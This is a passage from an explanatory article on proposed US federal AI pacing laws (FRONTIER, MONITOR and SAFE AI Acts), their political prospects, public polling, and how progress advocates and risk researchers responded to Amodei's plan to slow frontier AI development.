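|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model |
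| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | Releases would wait for approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for unintended harm to others | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

A rule about releases does little to slow self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model in its own research. The SAFE AI Act addresses this directly, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, voluntary measures would have to take their place until July 2028, well after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei fears an internet-wide attack.

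None of the three would override stronger state laws. Amodei agrees that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and adds that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports both points but rejects the plan's assumption that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks of superintelligence very small.

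In September, Garekar wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident. Democrats have since won both houses, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In early November, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails if they left America close to China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

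Voters are less divided. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought so, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Congress can't infer from this which limit they want. People may think AI is developing too fast because they worry about jobs or children's use of chatbots, and a waiting period for research models wouldn't directly address either. When Rethink Priorities asked about the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, it estimated that 51% of Americans would support it and 25% would oppose it, a much narrower margin.

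### How progress advocates answered

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", saying that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that suit it (Fortune 2026). Cowen and his co-blogger Alex Tabarrok reject the standard version of this charge in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen 2026). Cowen thinks Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI, and that their rivalry explains their behaviour better than greed does. He hopes that their companies, Google and Meta will roughly tie for first place. A tie would prevent any one company from becoming too powerful, but it would also leave no company with a lead it could use to take precautions.

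James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, favours continued AI progress and had been deeply sceptical that a slowdown would happen, citing Washington's record on social media, AI's benefits, political polarization, the Trump administration's limits and competition with China. In *FP! Week In Review #43* (Pethokoukis 2026), written in August, he began to think a deliberate slowdown was possible. Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive were getting later despite frequent news of rapid progress, and he wondered whether forecasters already expected companies to slow down. Forecasters may also have decided that this progress left the hardest parts of human-level AI unsolved.

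The Institute for Progress has focused on preparing for automated AI research and widening America's lead over China. A wider lead would give American companies more room to slow down, but nothing would require them to do so. Yglesias, a strong supporter of economic growth, takes the risk of extinction seriously and thinks the economy could survive a downturn in AI, because the people and resources now devoted to it "would not otherwise sit idle". Rao presents slower frontier development as the accelerationist choice.

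The old division between the progress and existential-risk camps no longer predicts people's views on the pace of AI development. Musk signed the 2023 letter, founded an AI company within months and then supported Amodei's plan. Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, rejects Yudkowsky's prediction of doom and sees self-interest and elitism in Amodei's essay, yet he finds many of its worries reasonable. Risk researchers have been the harshest in criticizing pacing as too weak. Amodei, now its best-known advocate, still calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".
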